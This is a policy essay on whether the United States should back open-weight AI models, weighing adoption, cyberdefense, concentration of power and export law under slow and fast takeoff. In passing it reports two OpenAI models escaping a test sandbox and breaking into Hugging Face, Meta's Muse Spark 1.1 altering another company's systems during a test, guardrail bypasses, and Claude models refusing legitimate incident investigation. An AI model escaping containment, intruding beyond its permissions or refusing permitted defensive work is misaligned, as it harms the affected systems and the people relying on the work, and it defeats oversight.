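# Backing American open-weight AI models to win global adoption, under slow and fast takeoff

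## Open-weight models, American policy and takeoff speed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers and sells access over the internet. American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed. Chinese companies have published many of theirs, and programmers abroad now commonly build on three families: Qwen, from the technology group Alibaba; DeepSeek, from a startup of the same name; and Kimi, from the startup Moonshot AI.

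Some American companies, researchers and officials want the United States to back its own open-weight models so that developers, firms and governments around the world use and build on them. Once a model's weights are published, however, nobody can take them back from a rival or a criminal. Whether wide adoption justifies giving up that control may depend on how fast AI advances. It also depends on which models the country backs, because supporting a model that trails the frontier (the most capable systems at a given date) carries less risk than publishing a frontier model.

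### What the user gets and what the developer keeps

In 2025 Singapore's national AI program chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). A team that builds on Qwen3 downloads the model's weights, the code to run them and an Apache 2.0 license, which permits use, modification and resale. Qwen3 comes in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up little more than a gigabyte and the largest about 470 gigabytes, which requires a server with several data-center chips.

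The team then fine-tunes the model by training it further on much less text than the original training used, such as conversations in Malay and Tamil. This shifts the weights toward the new task. The result is a derivative, a new model that the team holds and can sell or publish. The team chooses which machines run it, so it can keep users' questions on site.

The team does not get the training data. Many researchers therefore don't call open-weight models open-source, a label they reserve for models whose data and training code are also public. Lawfare, discussing Meta's Llama 3.2, noted that outsiders can adjust published weights but cannot retrain the model from scratch without the data. They also cannot fully check what data went into it. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, said of Chinese models in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, "We might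 not know what's in there."

If Singapore had picked a closed model, it would have received an account and an address to which its software could send questions. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the altered weights on their own servers. The original developer has very different powers over a closed model than over one whose weights users can download. A third arrangement, in which a cloud company hosts published weights for a fee, falls between the two.

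| | Closed model | Published weights on a rented cloud | Published weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | The developer sets the price and can raise it | Hosts compete on price | The user pays for hardware and electricity |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch for misuse | The host can; the developer cannot, unless it is the host | Only the user can |
| Updates | The developer can change or retire the model | The user picks a version, while a host offers it | The user keeps any version indefinitely |
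| Cutting off access | The developer can do it, by choice or on a government's order | The host can; the user can move elsewhere | Nobody can |

The middle column matters because a country that rents its open model from a foreign host has replaced one dependency with another, though a milder one. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and that Singapore's choice may bring Alibaba's cloud more business from Southeast Asia.

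Even in the right-hand column, the developer keeps some control, since it decides whether to publish the next version and writes the license. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. A court in the right country would have to enforce the license terms.

Closed models also leak some of their capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model into versions of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on Qwen and Llama, that imitate R1's reasoning at lower cost. A rival can try the same on a closed model without permission. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes such a "distillation attack" as a large volume of unauthorized or deceptive queries meant to copy a system's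 capabilities. The developer of a closed model can at least look for this pattern and shut the accounts, but the publisher of an open model can't because it never sees the queries.

### How the contest arose

The United States led in open-weight language models at first. Meta popularized them with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese labs built their early models on it. The US government had restricted China's access to advanced chips in autumn 2022, so Chinese developers were short of computing power from the start and put much effort into models that need less of it to run.

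On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under the permissive MIT license. Its capability and efficiency shocked investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, users liked R1 because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough, though not the best model for every purpose. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, began publishing weights that June. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

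Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 17, 2026, bringing the open-weight contest close to the frontier. On the company's own benchmarks, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5. Within three days, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company had stopped taking new subscribers, but it still planned to publish the weights by July 27. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company short of chips rely on other firms' data centers to serve its model. Chan does not think American export controls fully explain China's preference for open weights, but he does think they make the strategy more attractive. If he is right, the controls have strengthened the competitor that American support for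 open-weight models is meant to beat.

### What "backing" has meant in Washington

Before 2025, federal policy mostly left open weights alone. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of certain closed models but, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts, excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration went further and encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute called this one of the plan's most striking departures from the Biden years. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the plan's support for open models surprised people because some officials worried that China was already benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

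AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived at Georgetown University, starts with commercial and academic reasons for open models. Startups can use them without depending on one vendor, many firms and governments hold data too sensitive to send to a closed provider, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan then argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America should have leading ones "founded on American values".

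The accompanying measures are modest. The administration proposed spot and forward markets for computing power, so that startups could buy it without signing long contracts with large cloud providers. It wanted to give researchers more access to private-sector computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program of the National Science Foundation. A Commerce Department agency was to bring companies together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. The passage proposes no payments for training open models, and the choice to publish remains "fundamentally up to the developer".

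An executive order issued the same day set up a program to promote American AI exports. Industry consortia assemble a "full-stack technology package" of computing, data systems, models and applications, and the government promotes the packages it selects. A consortium may include a closed model, so the program backs American AI in general and open weights only if a consortium offers them. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* suggests that bundling may make the sale harder. Governments that worry about technological sovereignty are the most likely customers for open weights, and a complete American package is close to what they want to avoid.

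In June 2026 the government also presented itself as a customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a new presidential memorandum, national security agencies are to adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for their missions.

The same month, on June 2, President Trump issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for safety review. Developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The order rules out any mandatory license for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model and does not distinguish between open and closed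 models.

That line came in August, after a quarrel over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of carrying out a distillation attack on an American model, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform built to evade detection. Within hours, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the prospect of sanctions, saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against restrictions, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, credits them in part for what followed.

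On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its framework for the pre-release review. Three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that it would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for models made by American companies, while MacCarthy reads it as covering Chinese ones too. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, according to the American press reports relayed in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On that description, Chinese models fall outside the framework anyway, so American open models would gain an advantage over American closed ones but not over Qwen or Kimi.

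Exempting open-weight models from the voluntary review is probably a larger favor than it sounds, because MacCarthy thinks a company that refuses the review risks export controls or some other intervention. Meta could benefit, since it plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. That model's closed predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, altered another company's systems during a security test. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the successor skip review because Meta plans to publish its weights. The exemption may not be permanent, since Xinhua also reports secondhand that open models could come under review later if their capabilities jump. This suggests that the White House exempted them because they are less capable than closed models.

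All of this rests on unnamed sources. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders.

Other documents from these months give little sign that the government is determined to win global adoption for American open models. The national security technology strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical areas, including AI, but Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in its 24 pages. The White House says its lists are incomplete, and a separate AI plan is still due. On September 29 it announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord.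 Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented them as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison does not separate open models from closed ones, but the distinction matters for open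 developers because a regulator can order a closed model off the market after release, whereas it would have to block an open model before its weights are published. An approval rule without an exemption for open models would therefore reverse the August policy and weigh most heavily on the developers that policy favors.

### Slow and fast takeoff

By the same account, the SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI progress. It would let the regulator cap how fast the capabilities of companies' AI grow. Pace matters just as much to the case for open weights.

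Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as today's to AI far more capable than humans. In a slow takeoff, this transition takes many years or comes after a long plateau. In a fast takeoff, it takes months or a few years, usually because AI systems have begun to do AI research themselves and each generation speeds up work on the next. The terms describe only speed, so a slow takeoff could already have begun, and a fast one could begin decades from now.

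Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some number of months, and this lag matters more in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, a six-month lag leaves the follower with a somewhat worse tool. If a fast takeoff packs ten years of ordinary progress into those six months, the same lag could separate a useful assistant from a system that outclasses every human expert, and handing over the stronger system would be a far graver decision. Adoption also takes time. Singapore's engineers have to adapt a model, and its agencies and firms need longer to build services around it, so the influence gained through adoption may come only after a fast takeoff is over.

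Each form of backing therefore needs to be judged separately on whether it would be worthwhile in both a slow takeoff and a fast one. Cheaper computing for researchers gives away no AI capability. Export promotion and government purchasing can favor open models or ignore them. Exempting open models from review carries little risk while they trail the frontier, but could do great harm once they catch up. Two bolder steps would go beyond anything Washington has yet adopted: publicly funding the training of open models that stay behind the frontier, and publishing the strongest models.

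## The case for backing American open-weight models

In July 2025 Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, called for an "American DeepSeek" in *The American DeepSeek Project*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wanted Americans to publish a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, along with its training data, code and logs. His aims were for researchers to use American or Western models by default again, and for cutting-edge products not to have to depend on closed, for-profit models. He wanted fully open models to have the abilities of 2025 models by 2027, so he was not asking anyone to publish that year's strongest system.

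A month later, Lambert turned the idea into the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a public appeal that others could sign. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he asked for at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs, the chips that train AI. China already had at least five labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one. Lambert wanted results in 6 to 12 months, and he warned that splitting the money among many small projects would leave none with enough computing power. The ATOM Project now calls for several such labs on its website.

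The appeal was bolder than the July proposal because it called for some open models that would be "the best models in the world". Lambert does not seem to expect that, since according to Turing Post he doubts that open models will ever catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 he also wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that publishing a model with no equal would pose serious risks. So in practice, his project would have America lead in open models, which would still trail the best closed ones by some months.

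Lambert's main argument is about research. AI companies spend most of their resources on the next model they need to train, while outside researchers work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to prove useful, and they need weights to experiment on. In 2025 much of the excitement was about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers did most of that work on Qwen because it was good at mathematics and code. Lambert fears that the attention of American researchers and businesses will keep moving abroad, and that the soft power that comes from building what everyone else uses will move with it.

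This part of the case assumes slow progress. Lambert told Turing Post that open models would drive "the next ten years of AI research". If AI systems take over most AI research within two or three years, today's students will have little time to do research that justifies the investment.

### Who signed the July 2026 statement, and what they sell

The position gained its largest group of backers after the release of Kimi K3, when the administration was considering measures against Chinese open models. Microsoft organized a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 235 companies had signed by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".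 They defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. They also concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

Most of them sell something that customers buy more of when models are cheap.

| What they sell | Some of the signatories | What they stand to gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More organizations need hardware to run models |
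| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Customers rent machines for models that the cloud company did not pay to train |
| Sharing and hosting of open models | Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Their business needs a supply of published models |
| Capital for startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | Their startups pay less for AI, and some build open models themselves |
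| Security software | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | They can adapt a model to defensive work |
| Open-weight models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | They stay free to publish |
| Mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Little directly, though Google also rents out computing power |

Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, also signed. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, by Artzi, points out that Nvidia does well when many organizations train and run models but none is strong enough to develop its own chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is harsher in *AI #179 Part 2*. He thinks the signatories want somebody else to make the products that complement theirs cheap while they keep their own products closed. He quotes an AI researcher who sarcastically looked forward to Nvidia publishing the code of CUDA, the software that runs its chips.

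Self-interest does not explain every signatory's decision. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed although they depend on selling closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Mowshowitz thinks they signed because the statement is so general that signing it has no downside. He has a point, since the statement doesn't commit signatories to publish anything.

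The statement's title also doesn't match the dispute that prompted it. The models under threat that week were Chinese. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that nearly 200 startups had just written to President Trump asking him not to cut off the open models they build on. Keeping Chinese models available to American companies is a different policy from building American replacements, and it reduces demand for those replacements.

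### From users to influence

The geopolitical argument starts from the observation that many users want a model they can run themselves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait a few tens of milliseconds for a distant server and must keep working when the connection fails. Companies also have sensitive data and do not want to depend on one vendor, which are the reasons the AI Action Plan gave. Startups are often drawn to open models just by the price. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a founder who cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing by switching to them.

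A drone needs a fast answer however quickly AI advances, so this demand would also exist in a fast takeoff. It might shrink, though, because a lag of the same number of months would leave open models much further behind in capability. Lambert concedes that the ability to customize open models could become "moot" if closed models get too far ahead.

If America offers these users no good open model, they take a Chinese one. Frank reports that Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, dropped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. By October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* had described Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that closed American models cannot win such customers back, because open models are often cheaper and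 companies can modify and host them.

Lambert thinks trust would help an American open model win over users of Chinese ones. He considers it very unlikely that Chinese models will sabotage users' code in the near future, but he says nobody can ever prove that they won't, and he doubts that fine-tuning a Chinese model solves the problem. Brookings expects American models to spread widely if they are at least as good as the Chinese ones, since people adopt the best model whatever its country of origin. Adoption is also quick. Lambert observed in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that a developer can win substantial use with a single good release and no sales force, so winning users doesn't require slow AI progress. But if users care so little about a model's origin, they will leave an American model just as readily when a better Chinese one appears.

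China might also stop releasing competing open-weight models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses draft export controls that Beijing announced in October 2026 and that may signal a retreat from open weights. Models already published would stay in use, but they would become outdated, and American developers would find it easier to win their users. A Chinese retreat would also weaken the argument that America must publish open weights because China will.

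Adoption brings a lasting advantage only if users stay, and supporters of open weights point to what people build around a model as a reason they would. Programmers write a harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs it through a task. Brookings argues that the maker of a closed model will build only a few harnesses, while anyone can build one for an open model. Engineers also learn a model's quirks, and researchers publish derivatives. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* counts more than 200,000 Qwen derivatives and treats the number as a measure of Qwen's power, though it acknowledges that downloads alone are not products or revenue. Model size also affects adoption. Meta's first Llama models became researchers' defaults partly because they fitted on common GPUs, which is why the ATOM Project wants a family of models in different sizes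 rather than a single very large one.

All of this takes time, so this part of the argument depends on slow progress. A fast takeoff could make a harness obsolete before its users had grown attached to it. AI agents that write software might speed up development, but they would also make it easier to switch to a rival's model.

The last claim is that whoever supplies the default gains influence over everything built on it. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault (2026) call open models the "default layer" of AI development and argue that its supplier shapes the incentives and norms of the systems built on it. The firm is an interested party, and described itself in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) as "a leading investor in startups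 and open-source AI developers". Just Security, which has no such stake, expects the supplier's country to collect the commercial returns and to have lasting influence over standards, security and trust.

Neither piece says much about how the influence would work, though Lambert is more specific about chips. Because American export controls limit the hardware that Chinese companies can buy, he expects their models to shift over time toward a rival software ecosystem, which would weaken American firms. An American default would presumably keep developers buying Nvidia's chips and renting American clouds. For standards, the best precedent is open-source software, which America gained power by giving away. In Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, notes that Americans wrote the most popular open-source licenses, that these reflect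 American customs and laws, and that disputes over them usually end up in American courts.

That power built up over decades. Llama is a less encouraging precedent, since it was the default open model in 2023 but had lost its lead in downloads by September 2025. The claim about lasting influence depends more on slow progress than any other claim in the argument, and it is also the one that justifies treating adoption as a national goal.

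Hedlin describes a different benefit that would not take decades. American labs could develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models, or build in safeguards that users cannot easily strip out, and spread these methods through new releases. Hedlin also thinks an agreement with China would be easier if both countries published frontier models, because their commitments would then be comparable. A proposal from a country that published none would look like an attempt to hold back China's industry. This could matter even more in a fast takeoff, but the safeguards would have to work before the models became dangerous.

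Hedlin and a16z use the argument to support different policies. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only when they deliver. Ramaswamy and Perault of a16z ask for public research funding, shared computing power and government purchasing that gives open models a fair chance. They also want the law to protect open developers from liability when others misuse their models. They argue that, in most cases, the company that brings a product to users should be responsible for harm. This protection would directly benefit the open-model developers that a16z invests in.

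### Strong models for defenders

Supporters also make two arguments that don't depend on persuading developers worldwide to adopt American models, and both might become stronger in a fast takeoff. One is that people who defend computer systems need models as strong as the attackers'.

Brookings illustrates it with an incident from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. The staff then worked out what had happened with help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. Hugging Face had reason to publicize the story because its business depends on open models,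 but it was still an American company that had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones.

A government can also cut cybersecurity defenders off from a hosted model. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that shut down Claude Fable 5. Three days later, The Next Web reports, about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Alex Stamos, signed a letter demanding that the government reverse them. Export controls could not have disabled a model already stored on the defenders' own machines.

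One objection is that attackers can download the same model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the joint statement three days later. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never sought a ban. But he disputes the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, he says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. Frank thinks this underrates the physical obstacles, such as getting a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and notes that closed models can give much of the same help. But the developer of a closed model can watch for such requests and refuse them.

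The supporters' case is stronger for software, because defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it. But they don't need public weights to do this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos through a program called Project Glasswing. The model could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. The partners could start repairs while attackers had no access to the model. In the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's guardrails failed to distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but this doesn't refute the approach, because the company could fix the problem by verifying who its customers are.

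R Street asks whether such restrictions control a capability or only decide who gets it easily. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert objects that the world cannot leave the security of essential infrastructure to one private company. A defender in a country or company that Anthropic does not select gets no access. But Lambert also calls it "a total blessing" that open developers need 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed lab can do, and he allows that cyberattack ability might one day make some releases hard to justify. He is reassured that running a model the size of Mythos would take, by his rough estimate, about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. That rules out most amateurs, but not a state or a rich criminal group.

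Giving selected defenders access first and publishing the model some months later would address most of these concerns, if the selection is broad. The defenders' argument therefore supports strong open models, but it gives little reason to publish the strongest ones immediately. In a faster takeoff, defenders would need good tools more urgently but would have no more time to install fixes.

### Concentration of power

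The other argument is that a few companies with closed models would hold too much power. The joint statement warns of single points of failure and weak competition. Brookings adds that a handful of dominant companies could shape regulation in their favor. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that a leading lab that decides who may use frontier models can begin to see itself as their governor and act that way, however thoughtful its leaders are.

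The worry is greater if progress is fast, because a lead of a few months could then be worth far more. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a commentator who objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. The commentator wanted to "democratize" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lambert wrote in 2025 that AI was about to give a few companies extreme financial power, and that making AI open was one of the few ways to reduce that power.

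But an open model can balance a closed one only if it is nearly as good. In a fast takeoff, six-month-old weights would do little to restrain a company whose own systems had improved enormously since then. Using open weights to check power would therefore require publishing models at or very near the frontier, where misuse is most dangerous. Lambert, though, prefers that the best models stay closed for several months. Even frontier weights would not equalize power on their own, because a company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies. Laws could also restrain the leading companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the choice between regulation and wide distribution a false one.

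Lambert also thinks open models help because they may slow progress at the frontier. Cheap open models reduce the profits that closed labs can reinvest and make investors less willing to fund those labs. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, replied, "What a stupid thing to say." Lambert agreed with Ball on the economics and welcomed the slowdown because it would give society longer to prepare. He does not expect the effect to be large enough to topple OpenAI or Anthropic. The effect would also have to come early, because investors can slow a takeoff only while the leading labs still need their money.

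## The case for keeping the strongest models closed

People who want America's strongest models to stay closed can cite the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, because nobody could have shut down a published model. Supporters of open weights also cite it, as a reason not to depend on closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both off for everyone, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

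David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic had bypassed Fable's guardrails and that the model could then help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow and that the problems it exposed were minor, already known and also present in rival models. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to additional safeguards. Whoever was right about the danger, the models could be kept off during the dispute and returned to customers with more protection only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

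The frontier-first position builds on this difference. Its supporters think the United States gains more from having the strongest models and deciding who may use them than from having the whole world build on them. They can accept open models that trail the frontier.

### What publication ends

The developer of a closed model can cut off users who misuse it, and it usually identifies them by monitoring. Some years ago, OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, that this would have been impossible if the models had been published. The hackers would have run the weights on their own hardware and never dealt with OpenAI. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* draft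 also notes that the case suggests adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't stop adversaries from trying to use it, but it gives the developer a chance to catch them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also loses the ability to fix a flaw in every copy. It can release a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Users can also remove the safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little skill or money, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions with every guardrail removed. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, but hundreds of versions without guardrails appeared after the release.

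Washington can also bargain with access to a closed model. It could offer an ally early use of a strong model for cyberdefense in return for stricter policing of chip smuggling. The June order was a crude bargain of this sort, since Anthropic promised safeguards and got its export rights back. A published model is available to everyone, including governments that have promised nothing. Hedlin may be right to hope that China would find an agreement fairer if both countries published frontier models, but America could then bargain only with the models it had not yet published.

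Finally, keeping a model closed delays rivals, because they can't download it and have to match it independently or distill it. In Anthropic's reply to the July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei estimates that distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of America's but can't make them equal. During those months, defenders can repair software and governments can test the model.

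These powers matter most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A developer that waits unnecessarily can still publish later, and the country loses some months of adoption, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't take the weights back. The country could probably win back lost users more easily than it could recover published weights, although developers might settle on Chinese models for good. Llama lost its place as the default within about two years, which suggests that developers are willing to switch.

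The argument assumes that closed developers can control their models, but according to the July statement published on Microsoft's website, closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A thief who copies the weights gets everything that publication would have provided. The two models that broke into Hugging Face in July also came from a closed developer. Without strong security at the labs, a frontier-first policy would therefore keep the models from honest users while the most capable spies still had them.

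Control over a model also loses most of its value once someone else publishes an equally good one. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. This is a good reason not to restrict an American model that merely matches Kimi or Qwen, but it doesn't justify publishing one that is stronger than any open model.

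### When AI does AI research

These arguments matter more if AI begins to speed up AI research. A lab would then build its next model partly by having the current one write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If the lab published the current model's weights, any organization with enough chips could do the same, running thousands of copies at once, fine-tuning them on its own research and training a successor on their answers. A customer of a hosted model can do some of this, but the developer can limit the account or refuse the work.

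A rival that downloaded such a model could use it to close the remaining gap, and would not have to publish what it built. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. He was writing about Chinese models, and he says that whether China publishes them is irrelevant to this danger. Whether America publishes its own does matter, because a secret project could start from the best American weights.

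In 2024, NTIA warned that published American weights could save foreign developers the cost of training, help them learn about model design and undercut the purpose of controls on chip exports. Chinese labs had already trained their own models using the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. But NTIA said the size of the effect was unknown, and its warning reflected a time when many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made abroad. Back then, an ordinary American release could give foreign developers something better than they had. Chinese labs now publish stronger models than most American open ones, so an American release would help them catch up only if it came close to the frontier.

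In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the blogger danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open models, argues that the danger lies in frontier development rather than in the open models that critics target, and wants that development to stop. According to danielms, current open models are not intelligent enough, and can't work alone for long enough, to improve themselves, and labs outside the frontier lack the computing power to use them that way. danielms also argues that the systems frontier labs keep for internal use are far ahead and probably pulling away.

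This is reassuring about the models that are open today. But the frontier-first argument is about releasing models that *can* do the research, and by danielms's own account those are inside the closed labs. Most people who might download such a model lack the computing power to do research with it. A state or a large company could still do some, though a shortage of chips would limit how much. So the more progress depends on computing power, the more America can rely on chip controls and the less it needs to keep the weights secret.

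### What export law can reach

American export rules, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover technology and software as well as physical goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, that counts as an export to the person's home country. The rules don't cover "published" material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this exception reflects First Amendment values of free access to information.

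Model weights fit the legal concept of technology well, because together with the model's architecture they are the whole working system. But the law makes an exception for published material, so if the government restricted exports of a model's weights, the developer would need a license to send them to one engineer in Beijing, though not to post them for the whole world.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first export category for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited it to "certain advanced closed-weight" models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to smuggle a model weaker than one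 they could download. Whenever a new open model from any country surpassed the previous best, more closed models would have become exempt.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies first had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule was still law in June 2026, although Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe it as already rescinded by then. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their deals against the unenforced rule, because the government has five years to pursue violations. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, on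 November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

Commerce used a different tool against Anthropic in June, an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a license and takes effect at once. The legal basis was doubtful because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Commerce might answer that customers can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in America a finished program as an export, even though an expert could reverse-engineer its source code. Anthropic complied anyway. The government therefore shut down a service that it had uncertain authority to regulate, yet a developer can take weights, which most clearly count as technology, outside the rules by publishing them.

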